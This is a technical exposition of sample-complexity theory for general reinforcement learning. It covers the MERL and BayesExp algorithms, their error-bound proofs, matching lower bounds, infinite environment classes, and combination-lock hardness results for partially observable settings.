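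MERL keeps separate records for gaps of different sizes. Level 0 is for gaps between ε/4 and ε/2, level 1 is for gaps between ε/2 and ε, and both bounds double with each further level. With K levels, δ₁ = δ/(32KN^{3/2}). MERL also tests an environment only at certain values of E, which grow roughly geometrically.

MERL uses returns instead of counting transitions, as R-max and UCRL2 do, because counts do not work when no history occurs twice. It can combine returns from different histories in one sum because each environment gives a predicted return for every history, and MERL records only how far the actual return was from that prediction.

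PEL's likelihoods would also avoid counting visits, since every environment gives every history a probability. The advantage of returns is that they measure only what matters for value. Two environments may differ in every observation they predict and still predict the same returns, and the agent then doesn't need to tell them apart. But returns discard information. PEL rules out an environment immediately after an observation that is impossible in it, while MERL may go on testing that environment for a long time.

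### The theorem

MERL can fail to be ε-optimal while it explores or while it exploits. For failures during exploitation, the proof uses what Lattimore and colleagues call failure phases. A failure phase starts at a step where the agent's value is more than ε below the optimum, provided that step is outside any exploration phase or earlier failure phase. It lasts d steps. These phases are used only in the proof, and the agent cannot detect them because it does not know the optimum.

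Theorem 1 follows from three lemmas:

- With probability at least 1−δ/4, MERL never removes the true environment.
- With probability at least 1−δ/4, the number of exploration phases that begin while the true environment is on the list is at most

$$E_{\max}=\frac{2^{16}N}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{2}}\log^{2}\frac{2^{9}N}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{2}\delta_1}.$$

- With probability at least 1−δ/2, the number of failure phases that begin while the true environment is on the list is at most $G_{\max}=K\,E_{\max}$.

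The three failure probabilities add up to δ. Every error lies in a phase of one kind or the other, and every phase lasts d steps, so

$$P\left\{L\geq d\,(G_{\max}+E_{\max})\right\}\leq\delta,$$

where L is the error count. Without the smaller logarithmic factors, the bound is of order

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{3}}\log^{2}\frac{N}{\delta\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

This bound has lower powers of 1/ε and 1/(1−γ) than PEL's, and it does not require the environments to be Markov. The constant in $G_{\max}$ seems too small, because the proof bounds the failure phases level by level, and those bounds add up to 2²⁰ where the lemma has 2¹⁶. This does not change the order of the bound.

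### Why the true environment survives

Suppose the true environment μ is one of the two that disagree. The expected return of π is then exactly what μ predicts, so μ's recorded error is zero on average, given everything that happened before the phase. The sum of these errors is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler can use all earlier results to choose each bet and still cannot expect to gain or lose. Similarly, μ's expected error stays zero even if MERL uses past data to choose its policies and earlier actions have permanently changed the agent's situation.

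Each error is between −1 and 1, because discounted returns never exceed 1/(1−γ) and MERL multiplies them by 1−γ. By Azuma's inequality, the probability that n martingale steps in this range add up to λ or more is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2n)}$. When λ is MERL's threshold, this bound equals δ₁/n.

That is the risk of wrongly removing μ in a single test. If MERL tested after every phase, the total risk would be δ₁(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite and so gives no guarantee. It therefore tests only when E equals α, α², α³ and so on, rounded up, with

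$$\alpha=\frac{4\sqrt N}{4\sqrt N-1}.$$

The reciprocals of these numbers add up to at most 4√N. Multiplying this sum by δ₁ and the number of levels gives at most δ/(8N), which is well within the lemma's limit of δ/4.

Testing only when E doubles, the schedule UCRL2 uses for its episodes, would reduce the risk further. But the bound on exploration requires more frequent tests, so that MERL rules out a wrong environment soon after it has enough evidence. MERL therefore tests each time E grows by a factor of α, which is 1.21 for two environments and 1.008 for a thousand.

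### Why exploration ends

A wrong environment accumulates errors because its predictions are biased. Suppose first that the same environment's predictions are off by at least half the gap in every phase. At the smallest gaps, its total error grows by at least (1−γ)ε/8 per phase on average, while the threshold grows only like √E, up to a logarithmic factor. The total exceeds the threshold after on the order of 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) phases. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and two environments, this takes about 35 million phases, because the bias is only 0.00125 per phase.

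The difficulty is that an environment may be correct in most of the phases in which MERL records its errors. Suppose it is badly wrong in ten of a thousand such phases. The other 990 add noise and raise the threshold without adding any bias. MERL cannot exclude them because it cannot determine which of the two environments was wrong in a given phase.

Lattimore and colleagues solve this by averaging over the whole list. Every phase adds one error to the records of two environments, and at least one of the two is off by half the gap or more. So at least half of all recorded errors are substantially biased. They show that the biased errors cannot be so thinly spread among the N environments that noise hides all of them. For at least one environment, the number F of biased errors satisfies

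$$F^{2}\geq\frac{E\,E_{\text{all}}}{4N},$$

where E is the number of errors on its own record and $E_{\text{all}}$ the number on all records at that level. Noise on the record is of order √E, and this inequality makes F larger than √E by a factor of about $\sqrt{E_{\text{all}}/(4N)}$. Once $E_{\text{all}}$ reaches the order of N/(ε²(1−γ)²), again up to logarithms, the bias exceeds the noise, and the environment should already have failed an earlier test. Azuma's inequality makes it unlikely that it did not.

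As in the R-max proof, the agent never has to return to anywhere it has been. Disagreements about places it can no longer reach do not affect predictions from its present history, so they cause no more exploration.

### Errors while exploiting

When MERL exploits, the expected return of each policy it considers varies by at most ε/4 across the surviving environments. MERL chooses one of these environments and follows its optimal policy. For both this policy and the one that is optimal in the true environment, the expected returns in the chosen and true environments differ by at most ε/4. Rewards beyond d steps add at most ε/8 to the error, so the policy MERL follows is at most 5ε/8 below the optimum in the true environment.

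This would rule out an error if the agent kept following that policy, but it may start exploring at any later step. Any reward it loses by exploring then lowers its value at the present step. So the agent can incur an error even while it is exploiting with a nearly optimal policy.

Suppose the agent is in a lobby and will move at random into one of 1,000 rooms. Each room has a chair that gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever and a button that normally leads to Hell. There are 1,000 candidate environments, and in the i-th one, the button in room i leads to Heaven instead. Let γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. In the lobby, a policy's value differs by at most about 0.01 between any two environments, because each room is so unlikely. That is below ε/4 = 0.025, so MERL exploits. But once the agent is in room i, pressing the button returns 10 in the i-th environment and 0 in all the others, so MERL presses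 it. MERL's true value in the lobby is therefore close to 0, while the optimum is about 4.5.

The third lemma limits how often this can happen. If the agent is exploiting and still more than ε below the optimum, then at least 3ε/8 of the loss must come from future exploration. How much a phase can lose depends on the gap. If all environments agree to within Δ about every candidate policy, none of these policies can be much more than 2Δ worse than the best one over d steps. A phase at level κ therefore loses at most about $2^{\kappa}\varepsilon$. For the losses to add up to enough, there must be a level κ at which the agent starts exploring within d steps with probability at least

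$$\frac{1}{2^{\kappa+3}K}.$$

From here the proof is the coin-tossing argument from R-max, with failure phases as the tosses and exploration phases as the heads.

At high levels the required probability is small, so each exploration phase could involve many tosses. But wrong environments are also detected faster when the gaps are large. Each level up doubles the number of tosses per phase but divides the permitted number of phases by four. If the proof treated all gaps alike, it would have to combine the largest possible loss with the largest possible number of phases, and the bound would grow by a factor of about 1/(ε(1−γ)).

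Lattimore and colleagues point out that none of this would be necessary with a weaker count, which includes a step only if the action taken there loses more than ε, assuming optimal play afterwards. Dyagilev and colleagues call this the action-mistake count and prove that it never exceeds the usual one. In the corridor with a wrong door at the end, it gives one error instead of 690, because walking towards the doors is not a mistake. It seems a more natural measure of bad decisions, but it does not measure their consequences any more strictly than the usual count.

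### MERL in Heaven or Hell

Heaven or Hell is a list of two environments in which the first action decides all later rewards. Let γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which gives d ≈ 67 and nine levels. At step 1, each environment's optimal policy earns almost 10 over the next 67 steps in its own environment and 0 in the other. This gap is about 400 times the threshold for exploring, so MERL has to explore. The two policies are tied, and however MERL breaks the tie, it commits the agent to an action it has no information about.

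Suppose the action was wrong and the agent is in Hell. Its first phase brings a return of 0. One of the environments predicted this exactly, and the other has a recorded error of 0.999. A person would rule out the second environment after one reward, and so would PEL. MERL requires a total of 4.4 before it removes an environment after a single phase. It also does not stop exploring, since the wrong environment still predicts a reward of 1 at every future step. The agent goes through one exploration phase after another with the following totals, shown here for some of the points at which MERL runs its test:

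| Exploration phases | Total error of the wrong environment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 11 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| 23 | 23.0 | 24.3 |
| 28 | 28.0 | 27.0 |

After 28 phases, or about 1,900 steps, MERL removes the false environment. From then on it exploits, using a policy that is optimal for the true environment. That policy would have chosen the other action at step 1, and it now receives no reward.

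The theorem holds in this run. Its bound is about 6 × 10¹⁴ errors, and the agent has made one, at step 1, since no step in Hell counts as an error. If the agent had picked the right action, it would have gone through the same 28 phases in Heaven and made no errors at all. (PEL's bound for the same problem is about 5 × 10¹³. It is smaller here because its constant is smaller, but MERL's bound grows more slowly as ε shrinks.)

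In this version of the problem, no algorithm could do better in the worst case. But MERL also gambles when it does not have to. Suppose the agent can give up one step's reward to look first and learn which door is good. MERL only considers policies that are optimal in some environment on its list. Each of these environments has a fixed good door, so its optimal policy goes straight through that door without looking. Allowing other policies would not help, because MERL chooses the policy with the largest gap. A policy that looks and then goes through a particular door whatever it saw has a gap of about 9, compared with 10 for going through that door immediately.

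A prior would make no difference either, because MERL does not use one. MERL explores where the environments' predictions differ most, and predictions of Heaven and Hell differ more than almost any others. In the lobby example, one environment in which the button leads to Heaven is therefore enough to make the agent press it, even though the button leads to Hell in the other 999.

### Infinite classes

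A finite list excludes even a single slot machine with an unknown probability p of paying 1, since p can be any number between 0 and 1. But machines with nearly equal p have nearly equal values, and the agent does not need to distinguish them. Lattimore and colleagues generalise this by defining a distance between environments,

$$D(\nu_1,\nu_2)=\sup_{h,\pi}\left|V^{\pi}_{\nu_1}(h)-V^{\pi}_{\nu_2}(h)\right|,$$

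which is the largest difference in value that any policy can have between them after any history. An ε-cover is a collection of sets of environments, each within a distance ε of some central environment, that together contain the whole class. For γ = 0.9, two slot machines with probabilities p and p′ are at a distance of 10|p−p′|. With ε = 0.1, each set in the cover includes machines up to 0.01 on either side of its centre, so 50 sets are enough.

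If the class is compact under this distance, a finite ε-cover exists for every ε. By Theorem 6, a modified MERL then satisfies the same bound, with N as the number of sets in the cover and 2ε in place of ε as the accuracy. The modified algorithm keeps one record for each set. After an exploration phase, it adds the smallest error that any environment in the set would have received. This protects the set containing the true environment from removal, because the true environment's error is zero on average. When a set fails the test, MERL removes all of its environments.

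Because the distance is a supremum over histories, two environments that behave identically for the first million steps and differently afterwards are as far apart as two that differ from the start. This is necessary because an error count includes late errors in full.

Even for compact classes, the bound can be far above the true sample complexity. If one rounds every transition probability to the nearest thousandth, there are about 10⁴²⁹ MDPs with ten states, two actions and known rewards, and MERL's bound is proportional to that number. The corresponding factor in the R-max bound for the same MDPs is only S²A = 200. Lattimore and colleagues explain the difference by noting that what the agent learns about one state rules out an enormous number of MDPs at once, but their proof only relies on one environment failing a test at a time.

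### Classes with no finite bound

Theorem 7 states that for some non-compact classes, no agent has a finite bound. The obvious example is the class of all environments. For every policy, it contains an environment designed to make that policy fail forever, like those in the 2011 impossibility proofs. Lattimore and colleagues add that the class of all computable environments has no finite bound either, citing those proofs.

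One can also show this directly for a uniform bound. For any number n, each string of n bits defines an environment. At each of the first n steps, the agent receives a reward of 1 if its action, 0 or 1, matches the corresponding bit, and 0 otherwise. After that, every action earns a reward of 1. Each environment is computable, since a program can contain the string.

An agent that doesn't know the string can only guess. For γ = 0.9, its value well before the end averages about 5 over all strings of length n, while the optimum is 10. Since the shortfall is at most 10, it must exceed 0.1 about half of the time or more. The number of errors is therefore typically proportional to n. For any proposed bound, there is an n and a string for which the agent exceeds the bound with probability nearly one half or higher. Randomising its actions or having unlimited computing power would not help.

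The class of these environments is also not compact. If two strings of the same length differ at step k, a policy that follows the first string earns 1 at that step in one environment and 0 in the other, so the environments are at least 1 apart. There are infinitely many of these environments across all lengths, and no finite number of small sets can cover them. For a fixed n, the class is finite and MERL has a bound, but the bound is proportional to N = 2ⁿ. With n = 20, N is about a million, although no agent can make more than 20 errors.

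Compactness is sufficient for a finite bound but not necessary. Suppose the agent's observation at each step reveals the next bit. The environments are as far apart as before and the class is still not compact, but an agent that copies what it sees can be wrong only at step 1. Learning depends on how much of the information the agent needs reaches it in time, and the distance between environments does not measure that. Lattimore's thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, is accordingly cautious, stating that some form of learning is usually possible if the class is not too large.

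### The cost of computing the policy

The bound limits the number of errors but not the amount of computation. To choose between exploring and exploiting, MERL evaluates N policies in N environments, so with a thousand environments, a single decision can require computing up to a million values. MERL must first find each environment's optimal policy. For PEL, this is a standard planning problem because an optimal policy in an MDP needs to specify only one action per state.

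In a general environment, the best action may differ after every history. Lattimore and colleagues note that even if the probability of the next observation and reward can be computed in constant time, finding optimal values takes time exponential in the horizon. With two actions, two possible responses and d = 67, there are 4⁶⁷, or about 2 × 10⁴⁰, continuations to consider. Some environments have a structure that makes planning easier, but the theorem assumes none. In his thesis, Lattimore deliberately sets computation aside and studies only how much data an agent needs. In some cases he constructs agents that no computer could run.

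## Matching lower bound and a Bayesian algorithm, 2014

MERL's error bound is proportional to N, the number of environments on the list. Lattimore and colleagues showed that no algorithm can have a bound that grows more slowly than N for every list, because for some lists every agent makes a number of errors at least proportional to N. A year later, Lattimore and Hutter proposed a simpler algorithm, BayesExp, with a smaller error bound, and proved a lower bound that nearly matches it.

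### The 2013 lower bound

The hard class is a set of N bandit problems that use the same four states as the 2012 lower bound for MDPs. The agent waits, chooses one of N actions, and then spends a long time in a state with reward 1 or reward 0. In the k-th environment, action k is more likely than the others, by ε(1−γ), to lead to the state with reward 1. The agent knows everything except k, so it has to try the actions often enough to detect this difference.

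Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, had proved how many trials this takes. To find a machine within ε of the best among n machines, any sampling policy needs on the order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ) trials. For the four-state problem, this gives a lower bound of order

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{3}}\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

MERL's bound has the same first factor, but its logarithmic factor is log²(N/(δε(1−γ))). With N = 1,000, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, MERL's logarithmic factor is about 210 and the lower bound's is about 3.

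Ordinary slot machines cannot account for a log N term, because an agent can find a nearly best machine without one. *PAC Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandit and Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2002) gives a method for this called median elimination. The agent tries all the machines a number of times, discards the half with the lowest average payouts, and repeats this on the remaining half with a stricter standard of accuracy. The more obvious method, trying every machine equally often until all N estimates are accurate at once, does need the term, since it takes about (1/ε²) log(N/δ) trials of each machine.

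Median elimination discards a good machine only if about half of the others appear better, which is much less likely than a single bad machine appearing better. The number of machines halves each round, so the agent can test the survivors more thoroughly while the total number of plays per round still shrinks. The total over all rounds is of order (N/ε²) log(1/δ). An agent that then plays the winning machine forever makes no more errors than that, so no lower bound for this class can be of a higher order.

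### Environments that change at different times

Lattimore and Hutter therefore used environments that change over time. Their class has only two actions. The safe action always pays 1/2. The gamble pays 1 or 0, and its probability of paying 1 changes once. Suppose first that γ = 0, so that only the next reward matters, and let η be slightly larger than ε. In the k-th environment, the gamble wins with probability

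$$\tfrac12-\eta\ \text{ up to step } kL,\qquad \tfrac12+\eta\ \text{ afterwards},$$

where L is a very large number. The best policy takes the safe action until step kL and gambles from then on. (The formula in the paper has the gamble good at first and bad later. The order has to be reversed for the lower bound to work, because otherwise an agent could simply gamble until its luck turned, and would make errors only after that one change.)

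The possible changes divide time into blocks of L steps. At the start of each block after the first, an agent that has seen no improvement does not know whether the gamble has just improved or will improve later. The safe action provides no information, so the agent can find out only by gambling. If the gamble has not improved, each attempt is an error. If it has improved and the agent fails to notice, the agent may make errors for the rest of the block.

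To decide correctly with a failure probability of δ/N, the agent needs about (1/ε²) log(N/δ) gambles. In the N-th environment, the gamble stays bad through all N−1 earlier decisions. Lattimore and Hutter argue that the agent must be right every time, which gives

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^{2}}\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

errors, up to a constant. Median elimination doesn't help here, because the agent cannot test all the candidates at once. The evidence for or against an environment becomes available only when its block begins.

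This argument is convincing for the factor N but seems weaker for the extra log N. The gamble improves only once in any one environment, so the agent can miss only one improvement, and a failure probability of δ in each block is enough. Gambling for too long is also an error, but it produces the data the agent needs to learn to stop.

Suppose the gamble wins 45 per cent of the time before the change and 55 per cent afterwards. At the start of each block, the agent gambles until it has lost 15 more times than it has won, and then takes the safe action for the rest of the block. If the gamble is bad, the agent reaches that deficit after 150 steps on average. If the gamble is good, the probability that the agent ever reaches it is (0.45/0.55)¹⁵, or just under 5 per cent. The agent therefore makes about 150N errors, with a failure probability of about 5 per cent regardless of N.

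So this class by itself seems to support only the factor log(1/δ) when N is much larger than 1/δ. When δ is at most 1/N, the difference between the two factors hardly matters, since log(N/δ) is at most twice log(1/δ). Lattimore and Hutter only outline the proof in their paper and leave the complete version to a technical report.

### Adding the horizon

For larger discount factors, Lattimore and Hutter change the class in two ways, both also found in the four-state MDP. First, the agent stays with the result of each choice for about 1/(1−γ) steps, receiving a reward of 1, 0 or 1/2 at every step. This multiplies the effect of a small difference in the probability of winning on a choice's value by about 1/(1−γ). A difference of only ε(1−γ) then makes a choice suboptimal by ε, and the agent needs about 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) gambles to detect it.

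Second, the agent waits for about 1/(1−γ) steps before each choice takes effect, so a single bad choice counts as about 1/(1−γ) errors. The resulting theorem states that for every policy there is an environment in the class where, with probability greater than δ, the number of errors exceeds

$$c\;\frac{\log\frac12}{\log\gamma}\;\frac{N}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{2}}\log\frac{N}{\delta},$$

for some constant c > 0. The first fraction is the number of steps after which a reward has lost half its weight, about 69 for γ = 0.99. It grows like 1/(1−γ), so the whole expression has the same powers of ε and 1−γ as the 2013 bound.

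This second change increases the error count without making the problem harder to learn or the mistakes more serious. A count of action mistakes would not increase this way, so one of the three powers of 1/(1−γ) comes from how errors are counted.

### How BayesExp works

BayesExp combines the Bayes-optimal policy with periods of exploration. It gives all N environments equal prior weight and predicts with their mixture ξ. A purely Bayesian agent may never try some options, such as pulling a lever, and so never learn what they lead to. BayesExp therefore follows the Bayes-optimal policy only when the mixture's predictions about the alternatives are also reliable.

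It measures reliability by the total-variation distance between the mixture's predictions and those of each environment ν. For a policy π and the next d steps after history h, this is

$$T_d(\nu,\xi;\pi)=\frac12\sum_{y}\left|\nu^{\pi}(y\mid h)-\xi^{\pi}(y\mid h)\right|,$$

where y runs over all possible sequences of d actions, observations and rewards. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that ν and ξ assign to any event. If one forecast gives a 50 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and another 70 per cent, their distance is 0.2. BayesExp looks ahead

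$$d=\frac{\log(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/12)}{\log\gamma}$$

steps, beyond which all rewards together are worth at most ε/12. It also keeps a counter for each environment, which starts at 0. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the optimal policy of each surviving environment, together with the Bayes-optimal policy. Find the policy π and the surviving environment for which the distance from the mixture is largest, and call this distance Δ.
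2. If Δ is at most ε(1−γ)/4, exploit. Take one action from the Bayes-optimal policy, and add to each counter the squared distance between that environment's prediction for this one step and the mixture's.
3. If Δ is larger, explore. Add to each counter the squared distance between that environment and the mixture under π over d steps, and then follow π for d steps.
4. After exploring, remove every environment whose counter exceeds log(4N/δ²).

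In the lever example, the environment with a good lever and the mixture give different predictions for what happens after the lever is pulled. BayesExp therefore pulls it, even though the Bayes-optimal policy might keep the job.

Results affect the counters indirectly, by changing the mixture, which gives more weight to environments that have predicted well. An environment whose predictions keep differing from the mixture's is therefore probably wrong. This method uses all the information in the observations, whereas MERL uses only returns. The drawback is that BayesExp may also explore to settle differences unrelated to reward, such as the colour of the walls.

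In Heaven or Hell with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each environment is at first a distance of 1/2 from the mixture, so BayesExp explores and both counters rise by 1/4. The first reward reveals the true environment, and from then on the mixture predicts perfectly. But the false environment is still on the list, now at a distance of 1 from the mixture, so BayesExp keeps exploring. The false environment's counter rises by 1 in each phase and passes the limit of 8.07 after nine phases, or about 600 steps. MERL needs 28 phases, or about 1,900 steps.

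### The error bound and its proof

Theorem 4 of the 2014 paper states that, whichever environment on the list is the true one, the number L of errors satisfies

$$P\left\{L>\frac{416\,N\,d}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{2}}\log\frac{4N}{\delta^{2}}\right\}\leq\delta .$$

The proof has five steps. The first shows that BayesExp is unlikely to remove the true environment μ. Since μ has weight 1/N in the mixture, the mixture gives every history at least 1/N of the probability that μ gives it. Let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities that μ and the mixture assign to a sequence y over the next d steps. If μ is true, the expected value of the square root of q/p is

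$$\sum_y\sqrt{p(y)\,q(y)}=1-\frac12\sum_y\left(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)}\right)^2,$$

and the last sum is at least the squared total-variation distance. So whenever the mixture disagrees with μ, the probability it assigns to the data tends to fall further behind the one μ assigns. But it can never fall behind by more than a factor of N in total. With probability at least 1−δ/2, the squared distances therefore never add up to more than log(4N/δ²), the limit at which BayesExp removes an environment.

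The second step limits the number of exploration phases. Each phase begins because some environment is more than ε(1−γ)/4 from the mixture, so at least one counter rises by more than ε²(1−γ)²/16. There are only N counters, and BayesExp removes an environment when its counter passes the limit. The number of phases is therefore at most

$$\frac{16N}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{2}}\log\frac{4N}{\delta^{2}} .$$

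This step is much simpler than the corresponding one for MERL, which adds up noisy returns without information about which of its two environments is wrong. BayesExp can calculate its distances exactly before it acts, so the limit on exploration phases holds with certainty.

In the third step, Lattimore and Hutter show that the Bayes-optimal policy is nearly optimal whenever BayesExp exploits. At those times, the true environment and the mixture are within ε(1−γ)/4 of each other under both the truly optimal policy and the Bayes-optimal one. Returns are at most 1/(1−γ), so each policy's value under the mixture is within ε/4 of its true value. These two errors, plus ε/12 for rewards beyond the horizon, put the Bayes-optimal policy's value at most 7ε/12 below the optimum.

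The fourth step bounds the errors that arise during exploitation because the agent may soon explore. As in the proof for MERL, these errors are divided into failure phases of d steps, each starting when the agent's value is more than ε below the optimum. The Bayes-optimal policy accounts for at most 7ε/12 of this gap, and rewards beyond the horizon for at most another 2ε/12. At least ε/4 must therefore come from exploration phases that may begin within the next d steps. An exploration phase with distance Δ loses at most 4Δ/(1−γ), so a failure phase can occur only if the expected Δ from these exploration phases is large enough.

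The total amount of Δ is limited. Since the counters limit both the number of exploration phases and the sum of Δ², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of Δ to about 4N/(ε(1−γ)) times the logarithm. MERL's proof has to sort the phases by the size of the gap to make a similar argument. Azuma's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1−δ/2, the number of failure phases is at most

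$$\frac{400N}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{2}}\log\frac{4N}{\delta^{2}} .$$

The last step adds the two kinds of phase, which gives the constant 416, and multiplies by d.

### What remains of the gap

All four bounds contain the factor N/(ε²(1−γ)³). They differ in their constants and logarithms:

| Result | Logarithmic factor |
|---|---|
| Lower bound, 2013 | $\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ |
| Lower bound, 2014 | $\log\frac{N}{\delta}$ |
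| BayesExp | $\log\frac{N}{\delta}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$ |
| MERL | $\log^{2}\frac{N}{\delta\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$ |

According to Lattimore and Hutter, the only remaining gap is a factor of log(1/(ε(1−γ))), which comes from the length of the phases. This factor is about 4.6 for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. If the 2014 lower bound is established only for small δ, there may be a further gap of up to log N for large classes. The general bound does not appear to have been improved since 2014. Later work on general environments, such as Leike and colleagues' on Thompson sampling, dealt mostly with larger classes and with convergence instead of error counts.

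### The bound in numbers

A bound can be nearly optimal in this sense and still be very large. Take N = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, so that the agent only has to come within a tenth of the highest possible value. The horizon d is about 45.4 steps and the logarithm is 9.68. The bound is

$$\frac{416\times10\times45.4}{1^{2}\times0.1^{2}}\times 9.68\approx1.8\times10^{8}$$

errors. At one step per second, an agent would take almost six years to make that many. MERL's bound for the same problem is about 1.2 × 10¹³, or nearly 70,000 times as high.

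Exploration phases account for only about 7 million of the 180 million errors. The rest are failure phases, for which the proof makes pessimistic assumptions at every stage. For example, it assumes that each exploration phase loses as much reward as its distance permits and that each environment stays on the list until its counter is full. Any single problem may not be that bad in every respect. Lattimore and Hutter note that different choices in the proof would reduce the constant from 416 to about 200, which would roughly halve the bound without making the agent learn twice as fast.

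The bound is also the same for every list of ten environments, however easy they are to tell apart. If all ten are deterministic, the optimistic agent makes at most about 400 errors (9 × 45). For the hardest lists, the formula in the 2014 lower bound gives about 35,000, leaving out its unspecified constant. The theorems show how the number of errors grows as N, 1/ε and the horizon increase, but they are much less informative about how long an agent will need on a particular problem.

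BayesExp doesn't use the constant 416, so it can do much better than the bound. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for a simple class with γ = 0. There are N slot machines, and in the k-th environment machine k pays 1 with probability 1/2, while all the others do so with probability 1/2 − Δₖ, where Δₖ is at least ε. With probability at least 1−δ, the number of errors is at most

$$\sum_{k}\frac{4}{\Delta_k^{2}}\log\frac{N}{\delta^{2}},$$

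where the sum omits the true environment. Suppose there are ten machines, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, but the inferior machines never pay anything, so that Δₖ = 1/2. This bound is then about 1,200, while Theorem 4 gives 16 million. The agent does not need to know the differences in advance. Lattimore and Hutter attribute the improvement to the counters, which remove an environment as soon as its disagreements are large enough, whereas MERL tests its environments only at certain counts. They leave similar results for general environments to future work.

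Like MERL, BayesExp saves data but not computation. With two possible responses at each step and d = 45, computing a single distance requires summing over 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) sequences. The agent also has to find the Bayes-optimal policy, which is usually at least as hard as planning in one of the environments.

### Minimising errors by entering a trap

Both lower bounds, like the one from 2012, use environments without traps, where the agent has many chances to make errors.

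We can add a door to every environment in the 2014 class that is open from the first step and leads to a state where the reward is always 0. The agent knows this. If it goes through the door at step 1, it makes one error by doing so and, as in Hell, none afterwards, so its sample complexity is 1 however large N is.

The table compares this agent with two others for N = 1,000, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The gamble again wins 45 per cent of the time at first and 55 per cent later. The true environment is the last on the list, in which the gamble improves latest.

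| Policy | Counted errors | Reward per step in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Walk through the door at step 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Test the gamble in each block, stopping at 15 more losses than wins | about 165,000 | 0.55, with about 95 per cent probability |
| Always take the safe action | infinitely many | 0.50 |

The testing agent makes about 165 errors per block instead of 150, because its value is already too low about 15 steps before each test. The agent behind the door earns nothing but has the fewest errors, because it can no longer do any better. The agent that never takes a risk has the most errors, even though it earns at least 90 per cent of the highest possible reward at every stage, because it always falls slightly short of what it could achieve.

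The door has the same effect on the four-state class, reducing the number of errors an agent must make from the order of N/(ε²(1−γ)³) to one. The additional action helps only an agent that tries to minimise errors, and it does not increase the reward any agent can earn.

Lattimore and colleagues raised this problem in 2013 by asking whether MERL or a variant could match the best possible error count in every class, not just in the hardest ones. They called jumping into a trap "clearly sub-optimal by any realistic measure" and blamed the criterion, not MERL. They seem right, so the lowest possible error count is a poor target for a class that contains traps.

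BayesExp would not walk through the door, because it only follows policies that are optimal for the mixture or for some environment on its list, and none of these uses a door that is known to be worthless. This argument fails if even one environment has something good behind the door. Suppose a chair pays 0.5 per step and a button leads to Heaven in one of 1,000 environments and to Hell in the other 999. With γ = 0.9, the chair is worth 5 under the mixture and the button 0.01, so the Bayes-optimal policy stays in the chair. But the environment where the button leads to Heaven is at a distance of 0.999 from the mixture, well above the exploration threshold of 0.0025. BayesExp therefore presses the button, although the probability of Hell under its mixture is 99.9 per cent.

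## Partial observability and structured classes, 2005 to 2026

MERL and BayesExp work for any class of N environments, but their error bounds grow in proportion to N, which is enormous for most natural classes. There are about $2^{L+1}$ programs of at most L bits, so if the class contains every environment that such a program describes, each extra bit can double the bound. At L = 100, the length of about twelve characters of text, N can be as large as about $2^{101}$, or 2.5 × 10³⁰. The natural logarithm of that number is about 70, so a bound proportional to log N would be far smaller.

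For finite MDPs, direct methods already achieve a sample complexity close to log N, where N is the size of a cover of the class. Lattimore and colleagues point out that a cover of the MDPs with S states is exponentially large in S, although the sample complexity grows at most quadratically in S. The logarithm of the cover's size is roughly proportional to S²A, the same factor as in the R-max bound.

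Learning is fast when each observation rules out many candidates. Suppose an agent sees 20 binary features, and the right action depends on whether an odd number of features in some unknown subset are switched on. There are 2²⁰ subsets, so there are about a million possible policies, but an agent that knows the right action in 20 suitably chosen situations can work out all the others by addition. Mou, Wen and Chen (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with Policy Space Generalization*, capture this kind of structure with the eluder dimension, which is 20 in this example. It is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each right action cannot be deduced from the earlier ones. For deterministic environments with a unique optimal policy, they give an algorithm whose regret is proportional to this dimension instead of the number of policies. The algorithm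 learns in episodes, with the environment returning to its starting point after a fixed number of steps.

### The combination lock

A combination lock with ten steps and four actions per step also has about a million candidates, since 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰. The learner receives a reward of 1 if all ten actions are right and 0 otherwise, and then the lock resets. A failed attempt rules out only one sequence. If every sequence is equally likely, any learner needs about 524,000 attempts on average. With A actions and H steps, it needs on the order of $A^H$ attempts, so no algorithm can have a bound proportional to log N for every class.

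*PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) used the lock to prove a lower bound for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In a POMDP, the environment has a state as in an MDP, but the agent sees only an observation, which may contain little information about the state. The paper's lock has a good and a bad state at each step. The right action leads from one good state to the next, while any other action leads to the bad states, where the agent stays until the episode ends. The observation contains only the step number.

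They also made the reward random. It is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε after the right sequence and with probability 1/2 after any other. Finding the right sequence is then equivalent to finding the best of $A^H$ slot machines, which takes on the order of $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For the lock with ten steps and ε = 0.1, their proof implies that no algorithm has more than a two-thirds chance of success within 1.4 million episodes.

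This lock has only 20 hidden states, and its transitions are deterministic. It is hard only because the agent can't tell which action was wrong. If the agent could see whether it was in a good or a bad state, it would notice each wrong action immediately, and in the version without noise it would fail at most 30 times, three times for each step.

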